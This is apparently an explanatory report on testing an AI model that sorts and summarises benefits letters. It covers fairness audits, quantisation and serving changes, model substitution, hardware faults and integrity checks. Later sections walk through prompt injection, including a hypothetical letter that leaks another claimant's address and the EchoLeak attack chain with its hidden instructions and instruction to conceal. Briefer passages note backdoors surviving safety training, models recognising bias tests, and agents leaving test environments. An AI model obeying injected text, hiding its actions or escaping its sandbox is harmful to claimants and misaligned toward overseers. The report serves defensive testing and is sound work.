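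The office could take 500 urgent letters, make a second version of each with a different name, and run both versions through the model. Suppose the model flags both versions of 430 letters, neither version of 30, only the first version of another 30, and only the second version of the last 10. Recall is then 92% for the first set of names and 88% for the second. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the 40 pairs in which the model flagged only one version, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. Two unrelated sets of 500 letters with the same recall rates would give a wider interval, from about 0.3 to 7.7 points.

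To test whether language causes the gap, the office could have the 200 urgent English letters translated into Spanish. If recall falls from 90% to about 75%, the language alone would account for the gap. If it stays near 90%, the cause is more likely to be what Spanish-speaking claimants write about, or how they phrase it. The translations would not fully reproduce that phrasing, because translators write tidier Spanish than most people facing eviction.

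Testing a model with names alone can miss bias that other cues would reveal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Dialect is another cue, and it can have a large effect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated tweets in standard and African American English one at a time. They rated standard English as more articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, but the difference for determination was under 0.2. Some gaps grew when the models saw the two versions together.

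*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found little difference between groups when only the names changed. The researchers sent five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black-sounding names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white-sounding names, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more.

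Vohra and Ravikiran took precautions worth copying. They planted disparities of known size to check that the method could find them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. When four candidates had identical applications, the models tied them every time, and their answers to follow-up questions usually described the request as looking like a fairness or bias test. So they also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, where the models' responses mentioned a possible test unprompted only 2% of the time. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, so a tester who doesn't shuffle the order could mistake one effect for the other.

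### An audit of care records

The published audit closest to the office's work is *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took a London council's real notes about older people and made a male and a female version of each. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries from 617 pairs of notes. Two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were open-weight models from 2024, and the other two, T5 and BART, were older.

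Rickman put most of the effort into making the pairs comparable. Rickman removed notes that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, and dropped any pair whose sentences didn't match in number and length. Rickman also tested three sentiment-scoring programs and discarded one because it scored the paired originals differently by gender. Otherwise, Rickman could have mistaken that program's bias for bias in the summarising models.

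Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, but Gemma's did. Gemma used 4.7% more terms about physical health for men than for women (15,065 compared with 14,391) and 8% more terms about mental health. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so Gemma was mostly leaving things out of the women's summaries.

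The average effects are small, and the tests on whole themes probably overstate the certainty of the results because they treat words from repeated summaries of the same notes as independent. The results for individual words are stronger evidence because they also had to pass a test that compared summaries of the same note. Rickman didn't measure whether the summaries changed any care worker's decisions. Still, councils allocate care by need, and a summary that leaves out a chest infection makes the person's need look smaller.

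Gemma and Llama 3 differed even though both were open-weight models of similar size from the same year, so the office can't infer fairness from a model's type or reputation. BART, the kind of model DWP uses to scan its post, also showed some differences, but DWP uses it to pick out documents, not summarise them, so that result doesn't apply there.

### When the office may not collect group data

The law or the office's own policy may rule out asking claimants about their ethnicity or religion. Some comparisons don't need that information, because testers can see what language a letter is written in, and they assign the groups in matched texts themselves. The office could also ask a sample of claimants to volunteer the information for testing only, and store the answers where caseworkers and the model can't access them. The EEOC's old guidelines let employers with many applicants keep such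 records for a sample, provided it was large enough and suited to the applicant population.

Guessing people's groups from their names or postcodes makes the measured gap between groups less accurate. If the guesses are wrong for 20% of the people in each of two equal-sized groups, a true gap of 15 points will be measured as 9. The guesses may also count as sensitive data.

Deleting names doesn't prevent a model from detecting which group a person belongs to. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work on nine open-weight models in which the prose of résumés still revealed identity after identifying details had been removed.

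Some officials object to collecting the data at all. On the day the EEOC dropped its hiring guidelines, it ended a 60-year-old requirement for larger employers to report the race and sex of their workers. According to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that such figures encourage people to assume that any disparity is discrimination, and push employers towards illegal quotas. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" and would only make it harder to prove.

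Lucas's worry is partly justified for selection rates, because an employer can improve them simply by hiring to a target. It is less justified for recall, which is measured only on letters that staff have judged urgent. The office closes the recall gap between Spanish and English letters by finding more of the urgent Spanish ones, and it doesn't have to remove the flag from any English letter to do so.

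### Fairness as a policy choice

A more basic objection, that fairness is a policy choice and so there is nothing to test, is partly right. No calculation can determine which groups the office should compare, which harm matters most or how large a gap to tolerate, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to say how to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies that a model is fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, the model will fail some other criterion. But the theorem applies to any difference in the data, including harmless ones. For example, Spanish letters contain more tildes than English ones, so a model could fail a criterion that compared tildes without harming anyone. The proof is a good reason never to write "certified fair" in a report, but it doesn't justify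 ignoring a 15-point gap in recall.

Once someone has chosen a standard of fairness, testing can show whether the model meets it. If the office's director decides that recall in Spanish must be within 5 points of recall in English, the test above shows that the model fails, because even the low end of the interval for the gap is about 8 points. Similarly, how much risk of a break-in to accept is a policy choice, but an assessor can still check who has access to the letters.

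Before settling on a 5-point limit, the director should know how many letters staff would have to read to check it. If true recall is 90% in both languages, the office needs about 280 urgent letters in each to measure the difference in recall to within 5 points either way, and more to allow for an unlucky sample. If 2 in 100 letters are urgent, staff would have to read about 14,000 Spanish letters to find that many. An office that receives 1,000 Spanish letters a month would need more than a year to collect them. Until then, staff could read every Spanish letter as it arrives, which would also produce the labels for the test.

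## Making sure the model that was tested is the model that runs

The benefits office now has test results for its model, including 90% recall on urgent letters and a 15-point gap between English and Spanish. Those results hold only for the weights, instructions, settings and serving software that were tested. Engineers change all of these for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or fixing a bug. Because they have permission to make these changes, no security alarm goes off, and the office could end up running a model that nobody has tested.

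In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using. They define a hosted model by its exact variant, provider, interface, text limit, price, speed, reliability and date of measurement. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) use "service integrity" to mean that a customer gets the model it contracted for at the agreed price. Only 7 of the 120 studies in their review of hosted-model security deal with service integrity.

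### Lower precision

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights. At 4 bits, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the model is about a quarter of its original size. Teams often check that the smaller version still writes well and assume that it is still safe.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a model that keeps its quality when quantized also stays safe. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and precision tested, quality held steady or improved while the model refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often. One 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8 points higher on quality and refused 62 points less often. A team that tested safety only when quality looked poor would have approved this version without a safety test.

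Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer jailbreak prompts. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of them, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it wasn't simply safer. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to continue a harmful reply that Kaya had begun for it. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average shift was close to zero. A different 4-bit method shifted neither model, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict how a model's behaviour will change.

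Attack test results don't carry over reliably either. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports strings of text that had no effect on an unquantised model but jailbroke its quantised versions. In Qwen3-4B, safeguards and bias could get worse after quantisation while truthfulness stayed more stable.

Most of these experiments used small models and measured refusals, which matter little to an office that sorts letters. The office can't use their figures to predict its own recall, but the results are a good reason to measure recall again.

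A server can also reduce precision by compressing the cache, the working memory that holds the text so far. This doesn't change the model's file, so a checksum of the weights would stay the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives results for Mistral-7B on 320 harmful prompts. Refusals fell only from 114 with the normal cache to 107 with a 4-bit one, because the model complied with about 23 prompts it had previously refused but also refused about 16 others that it had not.

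### A paired retest

Suppose the office quantises its model and runs the same 300 urgent letters through both versions.

| | Flagged after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged before** | 258 | 12 |
| **Missed before** | 2 | 28 |

Recall has fallen from 270 of 300 letters (90%) to 260 (87%). As with the letters that differed only in the name, the evidence comes from the pairs in which the two results disagree, of which there are 14 here. The exact McNemar test, which Kaya also used, is calculated from only those pairs.

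If quantisation made no difference overall, each of those 14 letters would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer going in the new version's favour is

(1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 106 / 16,384 = 0.0065

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.013, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

The p-value doesn't show how big the drop is. The estimate and its approximate 95% interval, in percentage points, are

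100 × [(12 − 2) ± 1.96 × √(14 − 10²/300)] / 300 = 3.3 ± 2.4

With 2,000 urgent letters a month, the office would miss about 67 more than before, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 115. Staff should also read the 12 letters the new version missed, since they may have something in common, such as mentioning a deadline only once.

A few changed answers are normal. In Kaya's experiments, 8-bit versions changed the judged result on 3% to 10% of prompts with no significant shift in the overall rate. The office should therefore look for an imbalance between losses and gains. If the model's settings include randomness, it should also run the original version twice to see how many letters change anyway.

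A high p-value wouldn't prove the two versions equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real drop. Kaya counted two versions as equivalent only if the 90% interval for the shift stayed within 5 points of zero. The office's interval runs from 1.3 to 5.4 points, so its new version also fails that criterion.

### Changed instructions and settings

The system prompt contains the instructions that a model receives with every letter. The template is the fixed layout around them, including the markers that show where the instructions end and the letter begins. If an update drops one of those markers, the weights stay the same, but the model may be more likely to confuse an applicant's instructions with the office's. A date in the template can also make test runs harder to compare, so Kaya had to keep the one in Llama's template constant.

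Providers also make changes of this kind. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that honest providers choose their own randomness settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. The paper classified 36 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model). Ten used very low-precision weights, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the customer's randomness setting.

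If the office runs its own server, it can detect a changed prompt without statistics. It saves the exact text that reaches the model for a few test letters, then checks after each update that the model still receives the same text.

### Bugs in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains how three infrastructure bugs made Claude models give worse answers.

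The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

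The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, or obvious errors into code.

The third appeared after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024 for a fault that sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and took it out in late August after rewriting the code because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable words return completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

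Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy controls, though a sound part of platform security, also made the fault harder to find by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it would make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

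A bug like the first one would be hard for the benefits office to catch with an occasional test. At a rate of 0.8%, only two or three of 300 test letters would go to the wrong server, and the model might handle those correctly anyway. At a rate of 16%, about 48 letters would be misrouted.

### Silent updates and substituted models

Some model names refer to whichever version is newest, so a customer who uses one can get a new model overnight. A dated version name prevents that, but the service behind it can still change.

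He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, measured providers of six open-weight models three times over 43 days. For each model and task, they picked the cheapest provider that was reliable and nearly as accurate as the best. Their choice changed in 4 of 17 cases over the first 13 days and in 2 of 18 over the next 30 days, mostly because of availability, but quality sometimes dropped without notice.

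The same model also performed differently across providers at any one time. In a small test, Llama 3.3 70B answered between 40% and 75% of maths questions correctly, depending on which of 11 providers served it. In larger tests, one provider's copy scored close to normal on general knowledge but far below normal on problems that take several steps. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well the same provider's copy will do on another.

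Earlier work had found similar differences. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 endpoints from nine companies with Meta's published Llama weights and found that 11 gave measurably different output. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared 34 pairs of providers, each pair serving the same model. Ten pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models do. Bruckner doesn't accuse these providers of fraud, because updated weights, permitted quantisation or caching could explain the differences.

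The evidence of deception is stronger for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a test to identify the model answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% of medical exam questions right through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identity test is probabilistic, and the three resellers may not be typical. Researchers had used such services in 187 papers, so some published results may describe the wrong model.

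### One flipped bit

A graphics processor (GPU) holds a model's weights in memory while the model runs, and a fault in that memory can change the model without changing its file. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that a program sharing a GPU with someone else's model could flip single bits in the model's memory. The average accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 71.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among a thousand kinds of object.

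One bit can do this because, in the 16-bit format the models used, one bit of each number controls a factor of 65,536. Flipping it turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, which can outweigh everything else the model calculates. Of the four flips the researchers tried, two hit that bit and ruined the models, while the other two had almost no effect on accuracy. The 0.08% is the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, though eight attempts were usually enough to do nearly as much damage.

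The attack worked only when the attacker shared the GPU and error correction was turned off for the GPU's memory. According to *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), error correction is commonly off by default on GPUs with this type of memory. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

Error correction is no longer a complete defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused errors that it couldn't repair, crashed a protected GPU about once an hour, and showed that an attacker could gain full control of the system. Avoiding GPUs shared with strangers is better protection. According to the 2025 study, renting a whole GPU through Nvidia's confidential computing feature, or dividing its memory between customers, would block the study's attack on another customer's data.

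If a bit flipped in the copy of the office's model loaded in the server's memory, a checksum of the stored file would still match. The office could detect the damage by regularly sending the server a few letters with known answers, and restarting the server would load a clean copy.

### Retesting after a security fix

Under section 3.1.3 of the US Defense Department's guide, if a scan turns up high or critical findings, administrators harden the infrastructure or application until they have dealt with those findings. Data scientists or engineers must then retest the model to make sure the changes haven't harmed it. If the team can't fix a finding before deployment, the authorising official must either refuse authorisation or justify the remaining risk in writing.

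A security fix can change a model's behaviour. At the benefits office, a new version of the inference server might fix a flaw but also do arithmetic in a slightly different order. The resulting rounding differences could change one word early in a summary, which could then change the rest, because each word depends on the ones before it. A stricter input filter might strip the accents from Spanish letters. A new size limit might cut off the last page of an eleven-page complaint. A firewall rule might block the retrieval database, leaving the model to summarise letters without the benefit rules. A vulnerability scan could find nothing wrong in all four cases.

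Anthropic's August repair wasn't a security fix, but it went wrong in a similar way: engineers corrected a real fault and exposed another one.

This DoD rule doesn't specify how large the retest should be or how big a drop counts as harm. The office could run the paired test on the same 300 letters before and after each fix, and set the largest acceptable drop in advance. A fix for a critical security flaw shouldn't have to wait for the results. The office can install it at once and have staff read more of the unflagged letters until the retest is done.

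### Hashes, signatures, inventories and attestation

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist forgery. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The office can record the hash of the model it tested and set the server to load only a file whose hash matches. This protection fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the recorded hash.

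A digital signature makes that harder. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved this exact file and that nobody has changed it since.

A valid signature doesn't show that the file is safe. If nobody noticed poisoned letters in the training set, the office could sign a model with a backdoor, such as one that makes it ignore any letter containing a certain phrase, and every later check of the signature would pass. Ordinary safety training may not remove the backdoor either. Zhou and colleagues note research showing that deliberately trained backdoors can survive it.

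An inventory records which parts make up the system. DoD wants integrity checks on models in addition to its list of software components. For the office, a useful inventory would include:

- the hash of the weights, and the precision of both weights and cache
- the system prompt, template and randomness settings
- the versions of the inference server and GPU driver
- any filters, and the date of the retrieval database

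The office can hash the whole list and print the resulting code on every test report. If the running system's list gives a different code, the report describes a different system. A program should build the list from the running server, because a person typing it by hand would enter what they believe is running.

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software a remote computer is running. A chip measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares the measurement with the expected one. To identify the model, the measurement has to cover the weights as well as the serving software. Zhou and colleagues report that running a language model in the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs slows most queries by less than 7%. But a customer can't check the attestation unless the provider allows it, and researchers have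 found ways to attack protected hardware.

| Evidence | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one on record | Someone changed the record too, or the file was bad from the start |
| Valid signature | The key's holder approved this file, and it hasn't changed | The model has a trained-in backdoor, or a thief has the key |
| Inventory | Which parts and versions the office believes are running | The list is incomplete or out of date |
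| Hardware attestation | Which measured software the machine loaded | The model behaves badly, or its memory changed after loading |

### What a customer can check from outside

Many organisations use a model that a provider runs. They send text to the provider's interface and get text back, so they have no model file to hash.

Zhou and colleagues define what such a customer should be able to expect. For every input *x*, the served model *S* and the contracted model *M\** should satisfy

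D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

Here D is an agreed measure of the distance between the two models' distributions of possible answers, and ε is a tolerance for harmless numerical differences. A single answer can't show whether the condition holds, since either model could have produced it.

Only one of the 50 defences in the review lets customers check the served model without the provider's help. This statistical test, from *Model Equality Testing*, compares many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the weights. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical change 77% of the time. The test requires the weights, so a customer of a closed model such as Claude or GPT can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues also examined seven groups of standards and regulations, none of which requires providers to let customers verify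 which model handled a request.

Bruckner's method is cheaper. The customer repeatedly asks the model for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compares the pattern of answers with a trusted copy's. This works because models favor some answers over others, and the favorites differ between models. Claude Sonnet 5 usually picked 47, and Qwen3-Max picked 42 all 30 times. An audit of 240 questions costs a few cents at most. It misses a different model about 9.5% of the time and wrongly flags the right one at about the same rate.

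If substitution is rare, that error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 5 in 100 endpoints serve the wrong model. The audit would flag four or five of them, along with about nine of the 95 that serve the right one, so roughly two in three alarms would be false. An alarm is therefore a good reason to question the provider, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse it of substitution.

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* describes a test for this that uses 200 ordinary answers and the claimed model's weights. When a substitute answered a tenth of the requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never caught it. A provider could also make that swap by accident.

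An identity check doesn't measure recall, so an office that buys its model as a service should also send its own labelled letters through the live interface, mixed with ordinary post so that the provider can't easily single them out. If recall drops but the identity check shows nothing unusual, the office should look first at its own scanner, prompts and filters. If recall and the identity check result change at the same time, it should ask the provider what it has updated.

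## Testing the model and its permissions together

An identity check can show that the benefits office is running the model it tested. The harm that model can do also depends on what the office permits it to do. Suppose the office now turns the model into an assistant that can open any of 200,000 case files to see what a claimant has already sent. The assistant also drafts replies to letters, and if a letter is routine, it emails the reply without a caseworker reading it.

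An applicant sends a letter that includes, in tiny type, a request for the address in another claimant's file. The assistant treats this as an instruction, opens the file and puts the address in its reply. Every part of the platform has worked as the office intended. The assistant's account has permission to read case files, the network path from inference to casework is one of the seven permitted, and the email service is there to send replies. The log shows an ordinary lookup and reply.

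The testers didn't record a fault in the model either. They had found that hidden lines worked 2% of the time, but they tested the model before it could open any files, when the worst result was a routine letter marked urgent. The office reasonably accepted that risk. Giving the assistant's account access to the files was also reasonable, but together the two decisions let a stranger read case files by post.

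### Why the platform carries out the request

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something harmless, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent this by telling the database in advance which part of a message is the command and which part is data.

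A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions in a letter, or mark where the letter begins and ends, but the model may still get it wrong. The NCSC therefore thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

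The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. Unlike the applicant, the assistant can open case files.

The Record describes an NCSC example in which hidden text in a CV tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview. The damage is one undeserved interview. If the system can also open other candidates' files and send email, the same trick can cause a data breach, even though the model is no easier to fool.

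The NCSC advises reducing both the likelihood that an attack succeeds and the damage it can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model, according to the agency, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could have stolen confidential information by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports.

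| Step | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an email containing instructions for Copilot | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The instructions read like an ordinary business request to a person |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and it retrieves the email along with internal files | Access rules that limit Copilot to what the employee may read | The employee may read all of them |
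| Copilot writes confidential details into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| The employee's screen tries to load the address as an image | A list of approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |

The request for the image then sent the confidential details to the outsider's server. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen an answer with what looked like a broken image.

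Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Both made it public on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users didn't need to do anything. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

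Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising a prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in production. That claim is too strong if Microsoft is right that no attacker used it. The technique also wasn't new. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. But the researchers showed that the whole chain worked against a widely used product despite four safeguards.

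A company using Copilot could have passed its own platform check throughout. Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability database run by GCVE is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning the faulty software ran only on Microsoft's servers, so a scan of the customer's computers would have found no missing update. The access rules were also working. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, they limited each employee to that employee's own data, which could still be sensitive.

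A test of the model's answers could have missed the flaw too. If testers had asked about a project and compared the answer with the project files, the answer might well have been correct. The classifier would have caught any well-known injection phrases they tried.

Microsoft's own assessors had a better chance, because the last two safeguards were ordinary platform components. Someone who tested every approved site could have found that the Teams service would fetch outside addresses. Reddy and Gujral list that step under boundary protection, the same SC-7 control that an assessor at the benefits office would check. But the finding might have looked minor to anyone who didn't know the model could be made to write secrets into an address. A model tester who did know that might have assumed the list of approved sites would stop the secrets from leaving.

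Microsoft has since disclosed more flaws in the same product that could leak information. In its notices for two of them, *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, Microsoft again says that it has fully mitigated the problem and that customers don't need to do anything. This is convenient, but it also means that customers can't inspect the repair and can only test the assistant from the outside, with their own permissions and data.

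### What permissions can limit

Willison attributes the danger of these attacks to a combination of three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. The benefits office can't remove the second, because the assistant's job is to read strangers' letters. It can still restrict which files the assistant can open and where it can send data.

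Suppose 500 hostile letters arrive in a year, and each has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰ = 99.996%

The office's supplier then improves the model and halves the success rate, from 2% to 1%. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is still 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

| | 2% success rate | 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 99.996% | 99.3% |
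| Expected number of successes | 10 | 5 |
| Records that one success can expose, if the assistant can open every file | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Records that one success can expose, if each session is limited to one file | 1 | 1 |

To bring the chance of any success below 5%, the office would need each attack to succeed no more than about 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the model met that standard, testers would have to run about 29,000 attacks with no successes. As with repeated attempts on the model alone, the calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Five hundred copies of one hidden line might all fail together, but the office can't count on attackers copying one another.

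The protection from limiting each session to one file doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Even if all 500 letters succeeded, they would expose at most 500 records.

The limit works only if the model can't choose the file. The office's software should match each letter to a claimant before the assistant sees it, then give the session a pass that opens only that claimant's file. An attacker could still write someone else's reference number on a letter, but if replies can go only to the address already on file, anything the assistant reveals will go to the person it concerns.

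Exposing even one record can be serious. It might contain the new address of someone who has left a violent partner, and that partner may have written the letter. Reducing the success rate from 2% to 1% is therefore still worthwhile, because it halves the expected number of successes.

Reddy and Gujral reach a similar view of EchoLeak. They recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal files unless the user asks for both, and they note that an assistant can leak only what it can see. In their table of eight defences, separating trusted from untrusted text helps against the early steps of the attack but doesn't stop the final leak, while strict limits on where the assistant's interface can send requests do stop it. They ran no experiments to test this comparison, though, and EchoLeak did get past one list of approved sites. An office that adopts such a list should therefore test whether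 data can leak through each site on it.

### A harm that permissions don't reduce

Even with tight permissions, the assistant can invent concessions. It can open only the right file and send nothing to anyone, but still change "I can't pay back the £900 by June" to "Claimant agrees to repay £900 by June."

At an error rate of 1%, the office gets 1,000 wrong summaries a month whether the assistant can open one file or 200,000. An attacker can also target the summary directly, for instance by hiding a line in a letter that says a doctor has confirmed the illness. The assistant can repeat that claim in its summary without any extra permissions.

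Tighter permissions can make summaries worse. Suppose a woman writes to ask why her rent hasn't been paid, and the answer is in her partner's file. An assistant that can open only her file reports that there is no rent claim. The office could fix this by adding an exception that lets the assistant open a second file when a letter concerns a couple, but attackers could try to exploit that exception. The office therefore has to measure accuracy again whenever it changes the permissions, and repeat its test attacks whenever it adds an exception.

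Caseworkers are the remaining safeguard against a wrong summary, and their performance can matter more than the model's. Suppose one model gets 1% of summaries wrong and staff notice 60% of the mistakes, so they act on 400 wrong summaries a month. A second model gets 2% wrong but shows the line in the letter that each statement is based on, so staff notice 90% of the mistakes and act on only 200 wrong summaries a month. Someone who tested only the models would choose the first because it makes fewer mistakes.

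### The Defense Department's four kinds of testing

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) published separate frameworks for four kinds of AI testing, which together cover these gaps between the model, the system and its users. The table applies these frameworks to the assistant.

| Kind of testing | What it examines | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
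| Model | The model and its data | How often are summaries wrong on letters that staff have already checked? |
| Systems integration | The model working inside a larger system | What happens when the assistant can open files and send email? |
| Human-systems integration | People working with the system | Do caseworkers notice a wrong summary at four o'clock on a busy Monday? |
| Operational | The whole system doing its real job in realistic conditions | Do urgent cases get help in time while a red team is sending in hostile letters? |

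DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains what each of the last three adds to a model test.

Systems integration testing checks for behaviour that appears only when parts are connected. Testers should finish testing the model on its own, make sure the rest of the system is stable, and then join the two in small steps. The office could first connect the assistant to the case files with email switched off, test that version, and then connect email. If it connected both at once, it would be harder to tell which connection caused a leak.

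Security is one of five things to test at this stage, along with functionality, reliability, compatibility and interoperability. DoD warns that parts with different levels of security can create weak links. At the office, the case files might have strict access rules while the scanner accepts any document.

For human-systems integration, the frameworks list 13 concepts, including workload, knowledge of the system's limits, and trust. DoD wants testers to check that trust is well calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its performance deserves, rather than simply to maximise it. A caseworker who accepts every summary trusts the system too much, even if most summaries are right. The guidebook advises testing the training with representative users, rather than engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews. It also says there are no off-the-shelf measures for two of the concepts,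 the quality of a system's explanations and unexpected behaviour that emerges in use.

CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* says that generative AI has made it "even more vital" to evaluate the person and the AI as a unit. The two models above show why, since the less accurate one led to half as many mistakes.

Operational testing exposes the system to realistic conditions and adversaries. It can begin early in development, and monitoring should continue after the system goes live. DoD suggests starting with a limited rollout and setting in advance the thresholds that trigger intervention. For example, the office might start with one town's post and switch off automatic replies if staff find more than two wrong replies in a week.

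These frameworks are better at identifying what to test than at explaining how. DoD says that existing methods assume testers can predict performance from a small number of test points, and that this isn't true of AI. It also leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to later editions of the guidebook. An office that wants to test an assistant for prompt injection has to design much of the test itself.

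### Designing a joint test

DoD's cybersecurity guide compares the infrastructure around a model to a "security wrapper" that supplies computing power and monitors for incidents. Platform monitoring has traditionally relied on the assumption that a workload does not act against the platform it runs on. A joint test does not rely on that assumption and shows how the wrapper responds when the model makes a harmful request.

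The office builds a copy of the live system and gives the assistant exactly the permissions it will have in use. Testers often grant fewer permissions to be safe, or more to save time, but either choice makes the results harder to apply to the live system. The files describe invented claimants, some with a distinctive detail, such as a made-up street name, that testers can search for in every outgoing message. The copy can't connect to the internet or the real email system, which matters more now that some AI agents have left their test environments.

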